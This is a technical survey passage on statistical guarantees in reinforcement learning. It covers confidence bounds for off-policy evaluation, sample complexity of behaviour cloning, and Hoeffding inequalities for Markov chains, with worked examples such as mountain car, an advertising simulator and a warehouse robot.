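Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for a lower limit on the expected return. Let X be an importance-weighted return and Y = min(X, c). Cutting the upper tail of a distribution can only lower its mean, so E[Y] ≤ E[X] = V(π_e), and any lower limit on E[Y] is also a lower limit on V(π_e). The bias needs no separate estimate because it errs on the safe side. Since Y lies between 0 and c, they can apply Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality to Y/c. With one cut-off for all episodes, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

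V(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and Vₙ are the sample mean and sample variance of the clipped values.

Lowering the cut-off shrinks the last term but also reduces Ȳ. The theorem requires the cut-off to be fixed in advance, because choosing it from the same episodes would make the clipped returns depend on one another. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one twentieth of the episodes to predict which cut-off will give the highest lower limit, and compute the limit from the rest. The same method gives an upper limit on the return when applied to the weighted loss, W(1 − R), whose expectation is 1 − V(π_e).

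The theorem was tested on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. A mediocre behaviour policy generated 100,000 episodes of 20 steps, and the target policy was slightly better. The average importance-weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, although values up to about 10^9.4 were possible.

| Inequality | What it uses from the upper tail | 95% lower bound |
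|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Chosen cut-off | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are vacuous because the return is already known to be at least 0. Working backwards from either printed figure gives a range of about 1.5 × 10^9, somewhat below the quoted 10^9.4, or 2.5 × 10^9. The difference hardly matters, because even with the smaller range, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 3 × 10^20 episodes for a margin of 0.1. The empirical Bernstein bound is better because it divides the range by n instead of √n.

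Anderson's inequality puts a band around the whole distribution of observed values, so it does not depend on the largest possible value. It requires identically distributed data, so all the data must come from a single behaviour policy. The best cut-off c for the new theorem was around 100, where the term containing c is only about 0.009.

Clipping works here because the very large weights are possible but contribute little to the mean. It doesn't help in the uniform example, where all non-zero weights are equal and a cut-off below that value shrinks every useful observation by the same proportion.

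### An advertising policy

The second experiment of Thomas and colleagues is about choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. The three worked at Adobe, which sells software that makes this choice. They fitted a simulator to records from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The simulator represents each visitor with 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two groups of advertisements at each of 20 steps. A click earns a reward of 1. When the policy chose at random, only about 0.38 per cent of steps produced a click.

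The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the proposed one about 0.086, an improvement of 12 per cent. Thomas and colleagues knew this only because they ran both policies in the simulator for a million episodes each. They tested whether they could establish the improvement from records of the existing policy.

After 2 million episodes, the 95 per cent lower limit for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's true return. This gain was too small to justify changing policies, so they collected 3 million more episodes under the old policy. The limit rose to 0.0803, an improvement of at least 5 per cent at the same confidence level. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million episodes. The paper prints the final limit as 0.81, apparently a misprint for about 0.081, since the new policy's true return was 0.086. Hoeffding's inequality never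 gave a limit above −22.

Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence on its own. By the union bound, all three hold together with at least 85 per cent confidence, so a company that checks repeatedly should use a smaller δ for each check. The experiment also shows that a modest claim can need a lot of data, even with only two actions and moderately different policies.

### Self-normalized estimates

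Instead of dividing the sum of weighted returns by n, one can divide it by the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN = Σ WᵢRᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

This self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it lies between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. In the uniform example, it is the average return of the episodes that agree with the target policy. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as n grows. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the return observed under the behaviour policy, whatever the target policy is.

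Self-normalization can greatly reduce variance. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a test on rankings of 14 items in which it cut an importance-weighted estimator's mean squared error from 314.8 to 10.6, while the estimator's squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0.

A finite-sample guarantee is harder to prove because the terms now share a random denominator and are no longer independent. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) prove one for single-step decisions in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*. They measure how much the estimate changes when one record's weight is redrawn, and multiply the estimate by a factor of at most 1 to correct for bias. Because the behaviour policy is known, they can calculate both quantities by redrawing the actions many times.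 They use Hoeffding's inequality only to account for the random choice of situations, where the values lie between 0 and 1 and the weights do not appear.

The theorem requires independent records and exactly one correct action in each situation, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others. These conditions fit classification, where each picture has one right label. The theorem does not cover episodes with many steps.

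Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare self-normalization with a simpler correction. They subtract a constant baseline β from each return before weighting it and add β back at the end:

β + (1/n) Σ Wᵢ(Rᵢ − β).

This estimator is unbiased for any fixed β because the weights average 1. For large n, self-normalization behaves like the special case β = V(π_e). The best β is the covariance of W and WR divided by the variance of W. Using it gives a mean squared error no worse than that of self-normalization, apart from a term of order 1/n². The result requires bounded rewards and weights. Estimating β from the same records reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, which developers can remove by estimating β on one part of the data and applying it to another.

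In the uniform example the best baseline is exactly V(π_e), so neither method beats the other for large n. Both leave the factor A^H in the variance per episode but reduce what it multiplies, from roughly the expected squared return to the variance of the target's return. For a target policy that succeeds 98 times in 100, this cuts the variance per episode fiftyfold.

### Doubly robust estimates

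A fitted model of the target policy's values can serve as a baseline that varies with the state and action. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. For a single decision with weight ρ and reward r, the doubly robust estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a)).

Under the behaviour policy, ρQ̂(s, a) averages to V̂(s), so the model's predictions cancel in expectation and the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. If the model is accurate, r − Q̂(s, a) is small and large weights add less variance. Jiang and Li extend this to episodes by working backwards from the last step. At each step, they add the discounted estimate for the remaining steps to r.

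Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives per-step importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the action ratios up to that step. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so their ratios would only add noise. Leaving them out helps when rewards come early, but not for a robot whose only reward is at the dock.

The estimate stays unbiased only if neither the model nor the target policy depends on the episodes used for evaluation. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the records into parts, fitting the model for each part on the others, and averaging the results. When the model and policy are fixed using separate episodes, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the doubly robust estimates, with a range that depends on the largest reward, prediction and action ratio. That range generally still contains a product of H ratios, so a good model reduces the typical error much more than it tightens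 Hoeffding's bound.

The estimator was tested on mountain car with 100 steps, three actions and 5,000 episodes from a uniformly random policy. With a suitable split of the data, it was more accurate than per-step importance sampling, with or without self-normalization, for all four target policies.

The name "doubly robust" comes from problems where the behaviour policy is unknown and the developer must estimate its probabilities too. A correct model of either the values or the probabilities is then enough for the estimate to converge to the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a stricter condition for the smallest possible variance in large samples: both fitted parts must converge, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. Both hold if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). These results apply only in the limit, so a developer can't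 use them to work out how many episodes are enough.

Even a perfect model can't remove the weights entirely. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator when each history counts as a separate state. The bound is a sum over the steps of the squared weight so far times the variance of what the environment does next. If all the randomness in the uniform example comes after the last action, the bound is again A^H times the variance of the target's return.

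### Coverage instead of A^H

The exponential factor can disappear when different histories lead to the same state, as in the bounds of Yin and colleagues. According to the economics survey, which cites Kallus and Uehara, the lowest achievable variance then grows polynomially with the horizon.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the data by a coverage constant. Let μ_e(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the target policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_D(s, a) the share of the recorded transitions that show this pair. With a finite table of states, the constant is

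C = Σ μ_e(s, a)² / μ_D(s, a),

which is the second moment of the ratio μ_e/μ_D on the data. For n independent transitions and a largest possible return V_max, the error is of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C ln(1/δ)/n),

apart from terms that shrink faster.

For the robot with 20 cells and four directions, suppose the transitions are spread evenly over the 80 pairs. Then C is at most 80 for every policy, and 4 for a deterministic policy that spends equal time in all cells. In the second case, C equals A and replaces the factor A^H. With γ = 0.9, an error of a tenth of V_max, and constant factors left out, the formula gives about 120,000 transitions for C = 4 and 2.4 million for C = 80.

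Amortila and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of a related method used Hoeffding's inequality, so its bound depended on the largest value of the ratio, whereas Bernstein's inequality gives a bound that depends on the ratio's second moment.

Their main result covers problems with too many states to list in a table. It assumes that the target policy's expected return from each state and action is a weighted sum of d known features, and C then measures how well the recorded features cover those that arise under the target policy. They also give a version in which the developer computes C from the data, but its bound is looser because d + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). This version still assumes that the expected return is linear in the features and that the transitions are independent, although consecutive steps of an episode are not.

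Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, treat whole episodes as the independent samples. They need about

C₀⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε²

of them, apart from logarithmic factors, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Their guarantee requires a known behaviour policy and values that are linear in the d features for every policy that acts on the current state alone. It also requires that no such policy reach any state and action at any step more than C₀ times as often as the behaviour policy does.

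Complete episodes matter because of states where all actions have almost the same value. The features can represent those values without representing the different rewards and transitions behind them, which causes problems for the usual method of estimating values backwards one step at a time. The learner of Tkachuk and colleagues skips such states by following the recorded episode and adding up the rewards until it reaches a state where the choice of action matters. This requires a record of consecutive steps.

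Two negative results show why these assumptions matter. Foster and colleagues (2022) proved that without whole episodes, the amount of data required can grow with the number of states, even if C₀ is small and the function class can represent every policy's values. Jia and colleagues (2024) proved that with whole episodes, the amount can still be exponential in H if the class is guaranteed to represent the target policy's values but not those of other policies. This does not contradict Amortila and colleagues' result, because their coverage constant can be very large even when C₀ is small.

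A polynomial bound can still be large. C₀ is at least A, because some action at the start has a probability of at most 1/A. With C₀ = 4, ten features, ten steps and an error of a tenth of the range, the formula gives about 10^13 episodes, far more than the 6.5 × 10^8 for importance sampling with Bernstein's inequality. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the polynomial bound becomes smaller than the importance sampling bound at a horizon of about 20 steps.

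For short episodes, then, importance sampling may give better numerical results. It also assumes only overlap and known action probabilities, and Jiang and Li argue that every extra assumption makes an evaluation less credible.

Coverage can also fail to help when the records do not show the full state. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step the agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. Only the final reward depends on the lane. It is 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The evaluator does not know which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its expected return is either 1/4 or 3/4.

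The behaviour policy begins with a random action. It then continues with probability 2/3 until it uses a gate, and afterwards favours the gate it used last. Every action always has probability at least 1/6, and after the first step the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. Coverage is good by these measures at every horizon, but passing through a single gate erases the effect of the first step, so an episode is informative only if it avoids every gate. This happens with probability (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2).

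Jajoo proves that the number of episodes needed to estimate the target's return to within 1/8 grows like (3/2)^H ln(1/δ), even if the learner has full descriptions of both possible corridors. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the best possible method needs 43 episodes when the horizon H is 4 and 143,982 when H is 24. Running the target policy itself for seven episodes would be enough at either horizon.

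## Predicting an expert's actions from recorded episodes

Developers can also use old records to copy the policy that produced them. In behaviour cloning, a developer records an expert, such as a human driver, fits a predictor to the expert's action in each state, and then lets the predictor act. The records do not need to include rewards. One example is training a language model to predict human text, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

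The final result can be worse than the training score suggests for two reasons. First, the predictor may disagree with the expert more often on new expert episodes than on the recorded ones, which is the usual generalization gap. Second, once the predictor is in control, its mistakes lead to states the expert never visited, so it may lose a lot of reward even if its prediction loss on the expert's states is low.

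### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this second gap can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a narrow path and can't return once it has left. The expert never leaves. The learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the path. It earns the reward for step t only if it has made no mistake in the first t steps, which has probability (1 − ε)^t. Its expected loss of reward is therefore

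H − [(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)^H],

which is about H²ε/2 when Hε is small. With ε = 0.01, the learner loses 4.2 of 30 possible rewards, or 15.2 of 60 if the horizon doubles. If it could step back onto the path at once, it would lose only Hε, which is 0.3 or 0.6.

The general upper limit is similar. By the union bound, the learner makes at least one mistake in an episode with probability at most Hε, where ε is now its average error rate on the expert's states. Mistakes lower an episode's return by at most R, the range of the returns, so the expected lost reward is at most RHε. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R = H and the limit is H²ε.

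To see how many episodes this requires, suppose the developer picks the predictor from K candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With n recorded episodes, the standard bound on ε is of order ln(K/δ)/n, so the bound on the lost reward is of order RH ln(K/δ)/n.

But fixing a learner's error rate is different from fixing its amount of data. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that in Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single episode.

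### Counting whole episodes

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) remove the extra factor of H by treating each episode as one sample and asking whether the learner would disagree with the expert anywhere in it. For a deterministic expert, let ρ be the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both would take the same actions and visit the same states, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. The lost reward is therefore at most Rρ.

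If all K policies are deterministic, the rest of the proof is short. A policy with disagreement probability ρ matches all n independent episodes with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most exp(−nρ). By the union bound, the chance that some policy with a disagreement probability of ρ or more matches every record is at most K exp(−nρ). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy that matches all the records satisfies

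lost reward ≤ R ln(K/δ)/n.

For the robot on the slippery floor, R is 1 and there are 4^20 deterministic policies. With δ = 0.05, 615 expert episodes are enough to limit the loss to 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality required 25,132 episodes to find a policy within 5 points of the best, even when every episode could be used to score every policy.

The error shrinks like 1/n here because a single disagreement with the expert rules a policy out. If a policy disagrees in 5 per cent of episodes, about 20 episodes will usually include a disagreement. Distinguishing a success rate of 55 per cent from one of 50 per cent takes hundreds of episodes, because both averages fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√n. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the number of expert episodes needed, whereas it quadruples the number required by Hoeffding's bound.

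The argument also explains why compounding does less harm than the path example suggests. A learner that errs on 1 per cent of steps, spread evenly, disagrees with the expert in 26 per cent of 30-step episodes, so a few dozen recorded episodes would almost certainly rule it out. Errors can go undetected only if they are confined to rare episodes, where they can't raise the average loss much.

Longer episodes do not reduce the number of episodes required. In an example from Foster and colleagues, each episode stays in one of two states from start to finish, so its H steps all contain the same information. Only the expert's action in the rarer state is unknown. If that state has probability 1/n, there is a 37 per cent chance that it appears in none of the n recorded episodes. The learner then has to guess between two actions, and a wrong guess adds H to the loss whenever the rare state occurs.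 The expected loss is about 0.18H/n, so with rewards of up to 1 per step, no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than H/n for all classes. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert for advice while it acts.

### Fitting probabilities

Many policies, including language models, assign a probability to each action. Developers usually fit them by minimizing the log loss, which is the sum of ln(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps. The environment contributes the same factors to an episode's probability under every policy, as with importance weights, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the recorded episodes most probable. Statisticians call this policy the maximum likelihood choice.

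To measure how far this choice is from the expert, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of whole episodes, P for the expert and Q for the policy:

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ)).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never produce the same episode. For one expert episode, the expectation of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ)), or 1 − D²/2. For n independent episodes, the expected product of these ratios is (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, that is also a limit on the chance that the product reaches 1, meaning that the policy makes the records at least as probable as the expert's policy does. A union bound over K policies then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

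D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/n

for the chosen policy. This is the method used to prove Hoeffding's inequality, applied to likelihood ratios instead of returns. It does not require the log loss to have a limited range, because the square root of the ratio never has an expectation above 1.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that the lost reward is at most 4RD², and they give a combined bound of 8R ln(2K/δ)/n. Their general theorem, which also covers infinite classes, bounds D² with a 6 in place of the 2, but the calculation above confirms the 2 for a finite class that contains the expert. The factor of 4 in 4RD² is unnecessary. An episode in which the learner departs from a deterministic expert has probability zero under the expert, so such episodes alone contribute ρ to D². Hence ρ ≤ D², and the lost reward is at most 2R ln(K/δ)/n. For 4^20 policies and a loss of 0.05, the number of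 episodes needed falls from 5,027 to 1,229.

When all the policies are deterministic, log loss and a count of wrong predictions select the same policies: those that match every record. In that case, the improvement over the classical bound comes from counting whole episodes, not from the choice of loss.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction that the horizon has no effect of its own, with rewards scaled so that the expert earned at most 1 in total. The loss did not grow with the horizon in the Atari game Beamrider, but it did in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. In that task, the network needed to represent the expert became more complex by their measure as the sequences grew longer, which corresponds to a larger ln K.

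### How the number of actions enters

The number of actions A affects these bounds only through ln K, which is S ln A for tabular deterministic policies, or HS ln A if the policy may change from step to step. The factor A^H from importance sampling does not appear, because every record contains the right action, so all other actions are known to be wrong.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most of order SH²/n, regardless of A, when rewards are at most 1 per step and the expert follows a deterministic policy that may vary with the step. Their learner copies the expert wherever the expert's action was recorded, so it can lose reward only by reaching a state missing from the records.

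The logarithm of A comes from the union bound over policies, which counts each wrong action in a cell as a separate way to fail. When the policy is a table, these failures happen together, because all the wrong actions in a cell remain possible until one visit rules them all out. We can therefore apply the union bound only to the sets of cells that the records might miss. There are 2^S such sets, or 2^(HS) if the policy varies with the step. The table compares the two ways of counting for the robot, with a permitted loss of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence.

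| Expert's policy | Counting policies, A = 4 | Counting policies, A = 8 | Counting missed cells, any A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 615 | 892 | 338 |
| May vary with the step | 16,696 | 25,014 | 8,378 |

This saving depends on using a table, where each cell is learned separately. A neural network must predict actions in states that don't appear in the records, so a general bound still contains ln K.

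Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that the order SH²/n is the best possible for policies that may vary with the step, even if the learner can query the expert during its n episodes. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can plan how to recover from mistakes, and the bound falls to order SH^(3/2)/n.

### Experts who act at random

If the expert sometimes varies its action in the same state, a single mismatch no longer rules out a policy. Foster and colleagues then bound the lost reward by a quantity of order

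√(σ² ln(K/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(K/δ)/n.

σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most R². As in Bernstein's inequality, the variance controls a term of order 1/√n, and the range appears in a term that shrinks faster.

A simpler bound is that the lost reward is at most R times D. For a class of 1,000 policies, R = 1 and a loss of 0.05, this bound requires 7,923 episodes, compared with 199 if all the policies are deterministic. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of episodes required is proportional to H for a deterministic expert but can be proportional to H² for a random one. It is proportional to H for a random expert too if no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount.

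The number of actions also matters more. A random policy stored as a table has a probability for each action in each state, so a quantity of order SA, apart from logarithms, replaces ln K. But Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order SH² ln(n)/n for random experts, which again doesn't depend on A.

Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average loss over many data sets, while Foster and colleagues consider the loss from a single one. Suppose there is one state, the expert takes a rewarded action half the time, and the learner copies the recorded frequency. With 100 records, the frequency is typically off by about 0.05, and so is the learner's return. But the frequency is as likely to be too high as too low, so the average loss is zero. Foster and colleagues prove that a rate of 1/n can't hold in general with even a constant probability, so a developer with a single data set has to plan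 for 1/√n.

### When no candidate matches the expert

All these bounds assume that the expert's policy is among the K candidates. If it isn't, minimising log loss can select a much worse policy than the best candidate. Suppose a deterministic expert acts for 30 steps and there are two candidates. Policy F copies the expert perfectly in 99 per cent of episodes. In the other 1 per cent, which start in an unusual state, F gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.01. Policy G gives the expert's action a probability of 0.96 at every step of every episode.

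The average log loss per episode is 0.01 × 30 × ln 100 = 1.38 for F and 30 × ln(1/0.96) = 1.22 for G. With enough data, the developer therefore selects G, although G departs from the expert in 71 per cent of episodes and F in only 1 per cent.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that minimizing log loss can give a D² larger than the smallest achievable by a factor of order H, however much data there is. The factor has no limit if candidates may give an expert action zero probability. Any method that fits each step separately can incur a factor of order H, whatever loss it uses. The proof of this last result uses a class whose best D² is only 2^(−H), so it leaves open how severe the effect is when the best candidate has a larger error.

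The factor becomes a constant if the developer compares the probabilities of whole episodes and limits how much any one episode can count. But this method must compare every candidate with every other, which is impractical for large classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor, even for a simple family of sequence models.

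### Continuous actions

A learner cannot learn to match an expert's actions exactly when those actions are continuous. A predicted steering angle may be within a thousandth of a degree of the expert's and still count as a disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a class of functions that a learner can estimate to within 1/n from n samples, although its predictions are never exactly right. The disagreement probability ρ is then 1, and the bound Rρ is vacuous.

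Small numerical errors can also compound faster than H². Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Any learner that has only expert episodes and returns a smooth deterministic policy can have a loss that grows like 1.05^H, up to a cap, or by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The learner can't determine from the episodes which of two systems it is controlling, and imitating the expert for one of them makes the other unstable. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help.

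The result does not cover every policy or data set. In their simulations, the error grew much less when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the expert's episodes are spread widely enough over the states. If the system is unstable, however, they prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in general. Exponential growth does not always occur in practice. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walker with continuous actions, its loss did not grow with the horizon.

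*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies dividing the range of actions into bins, so that log loss applies again. Finer bins increase A but require only modestly more data. The walker has six action variables, so ten bins for each give a million actions and ln A = 13.8, and twenty bins raise ln A only to 18.0. Rounding error is the greater risk. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that it can itself grow exponentially with the horizon.

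## Estimating an average from one long trajectory

The sample size in the bounds for behaviour cloning is the number of complete episodes, but a warehouse robot that runs continuously never completes one. Suppose its policy is fixed and its operator wants to know the long-run average loss per step. A record of 10,000 steps would be a single sample under those bounds, so the operator needs the versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains, which use the number of steps as the sample size.

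### Stationary distribution, spectral gap and mixing time

Under a fixed policy, the robot's states form a Markov chain. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that stays the same after each step. If the chain has only one stationary distribution, the average loss over time approaches the expected loss under that distribution. We write L for this expected loss and L̂ for the average measured over n steps. The chain is stationary if its first state is drawn from the stationary distribution. Every later state then has the same distribution, but the states are not independent.

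In the simplest example, the robot's aisle is either clear, with a loss of 0, or blocked, with a loss of 1. At each step the aisle switches condition with probability 0.05. The stationary distribution gives each condition a probability of one half, so L = 0.5. If the aisle is clear now, the probability that it is clear k steps later is ½ + ½ · 0.9^k, where 0.9 is 1 − 2 × 0.05.

The number 0.9 is this chain's λ (lambda), which measures how slowly the influence of the present state fades. In general, λ is defined using functions of the state whose mean under the stationary distribution is zero. Replacing such a function's value in each state with its expected value one step later gives a new function, and λ is the largest possible ratio of the new function's root mean square to the original's. It is 0 for independent draws and 1 for a chain that never moves. The absolute spectral gap is 1 −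 λ.

The mixing time is the number of steps until the chain's distribution is close to the stationary one, whatever state the chain started in. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. In the example, the distance to the stationary distribution is ½ · 0.9^k after k steps, which falls below 1/4 after 7 steps and below 0.01 after 38.

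Truong (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets*, quotes a standard relation between the two quantities. With 1/4 as the threshold and p_min as the smallest stationary probability of any state,

(1/(1 − λ) − 1) ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ ln(4/p_min)/(1 − λ).

For the robot, these limits are 6.2 and 20.8. The relation holds for reversible chains, which have the same statistics when run backwards.

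### Hoeffding's inequality with a penalty for dependence

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2021), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, proved that for a stationary chain with λ < 1 and losses between a and b,

P(|L̂ − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)) · 2nε²/(b − a)²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality with its variance term multiplied by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). The effective sample size is therefore n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). For the robot, the factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so 10,000 steps give the same bound as about 526 independent draws. The table shows the effect of λ for 10,000 steps and a loss between 0 and 1.

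| λ | Factor | Effective sample size | 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,333 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 50 | 0.192 |

Estimating the average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 14,018 steps of this chain, compared with 738 independent draws. The numbers of states and actions affect the bound only through λ. An operator who doesn't know λ exactly can use any upper limit on it that is below 1, though finding one from data is a separate problem.

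A real robot starts in a particular state, not in a random one drawn from the stationary distribution. Fan and colleagues account for this by multiplying the failure probability by the largest ratio between a state's starting probability and its stationary probability. If the robot starts in a clear aisle, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the error only from 0.059 to 0.065. Discarding the first 38 steps reduces the ratio to 1.02. This discarded part, the burn-in, needs to grow only logarithmically with n. Fan and colleagues conclude that the common practice of dropping the first 5 or 10 per cent of a run is sound.

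The loss function may change from step to step, so the inequality also covers discounted rewards. A longer run improves the estimate of an average because all steps have equal weight, but it barely helps with a discounted return, where later rewards have almost no weight. Suppose the robot earns 0.9^t for a clear aisle at step t. Its total return lies between 0 and 9, but the 95 per cent margin for a single run is 12.2, however long the run. The margin is wider than the whole range of possible returns, so the bound is vacuous.

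Losses must be bounded. For independent draws, Hoeffding's bound extends to some unbounded losses, such as normally distributed ones. Fan and colleagues show that this extension fails for a chain that sometimes stays in the same state, because it can repeat one extreme value many times.

### How the proof works

Like Hoeffding's, the proof starts from the moment generating function E[exp(s Σ f(X_t))], where f(X_t) is the loss at step t. For independent draws, this is a product of n factors. For a Markov chain, we can calculate it backwards from the last step by alternating two operations: multiply by exp(s f) at the current state, then average over that state given the previous one, which links the steps.

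Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, separates them by comparing the chain with the "laziest" chain that has the same λ and stationary distribution. At each step, the laziest chain stays where it is with probability λ and otherwise makes a fresh draw from the stationary distribution. If P is the averaging operation of the original chain and Q that of the laziest one, then

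P = Q^(1/2) K Q^(1/2),

where K never increases a function's root mean square. Removing every K therefore leaves an upper bound that is again a product of n factors, one for each step.

It remains to bound a single factor r. A convexity argument replaces the loss with a variable that takes only the values a and b, much as in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma then limits (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times ln r, apart from terms that contain the mean. Solving for r gives

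r ≤ exp(sL + ((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)) · s²(b − a)²/8).

This is Hoeffding's lemma with the extra factor, and choosing the best s as before completes the proof. Fan and colleagues proved the same bound with a longer argument. They showed that a lazy chain on the two values a and b is the worst case, then did the calculation for that chain.

### Why the factor cannot be smaller

The robot's aisle is itself a laziest chain. If it keeps its condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes a fresh draw, it switches with probability 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. Each loss has a variance of ¼, and losses k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. For large n, the variance of the sum of n losses is therefore about

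(n/4) · (1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)) = (n/4) · (1 + 18) = 19n/4.

If a Hoeffding bound held with a smaller factor C, the moment generating function of the centred sum would be at most exp(Cns²/8). Comparing the s² terms for small s shows that the variance would then be at most Cn/4, so C must be at least 19. The same calculation works for any λ, so no smaller factor that depends only on λ can hold for every chain. With 10,000 steps, the normal approximation gives an error of 0.043 and the Hoeffding bound gives 0.059, which is 39 per cent larger. The proportion is the same for independent draws with this variance.

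For some chains, the average settles faster than λ indicates. If the aisle switches with probability 0.95 instead of 0.05, λ is still 0.9, but blocked and clear steps mostly alternate, so their average settles quickly. For a loss function that does not change over time, Fan and colleagues replace λ with a quantity that such alternation does not increase, which lowers the factor from 19 to 1 in this example. Across a million randomly generated three-state chains, the original factor was on average 7.99 times the improved one.

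### A robot that never leaves its region

Now suppose the warehouse has two halves, and the robot starts in either half with equal probability and cannot leave it. Its average loss is 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. The expected average is 0.5, but the average over any long run ends up near 0.2 or 0.8, so the error stays at about 0.3 however long the robot runs.

This chain has more than one stationary distribution, and its λ is 1, so the factor is infinite. In *Hoeffding's inequality for uniformly ergodic Markov chains*, Glynn and Ormoneit (2002) show that a Hoeffding bound needs some condition on mixing, using an even simpler case in which every observation is a copy of the first.

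The recorded losses can't reveal this problem, because a run in the first half looks just like a run of a fast-mixing chain with a long-run loss of 0.2. The problem remains if the robot can change halves but rarely does. If the probability of changing is one in a million per step in each direction, the factor is about a million, and 10,000 steps count as about a hundredth of a sample. Independent restarts solve the problem, because each one gives the robot a new chance to enter the other half.

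### Other routes to a bound

Glynn and Ormoneit, whose interest came from analysing a reinforcement learning algorithm, follow the chain one step at a time. Let g(x) be the total amount by which expected losses, now and later, exceed L if the chain is in state x. For the robot, g is 5 in a blocked aisle and −5 in a clear one, since 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. Apart from a small correction for the first and last states, the total loss minus nL equals a sum of surprises, where the surprise at each step is g at the new state minus its expected value given the previous state. Each surprise has mean zero whatever happened before, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to each in turn, even though the losses are dependent.

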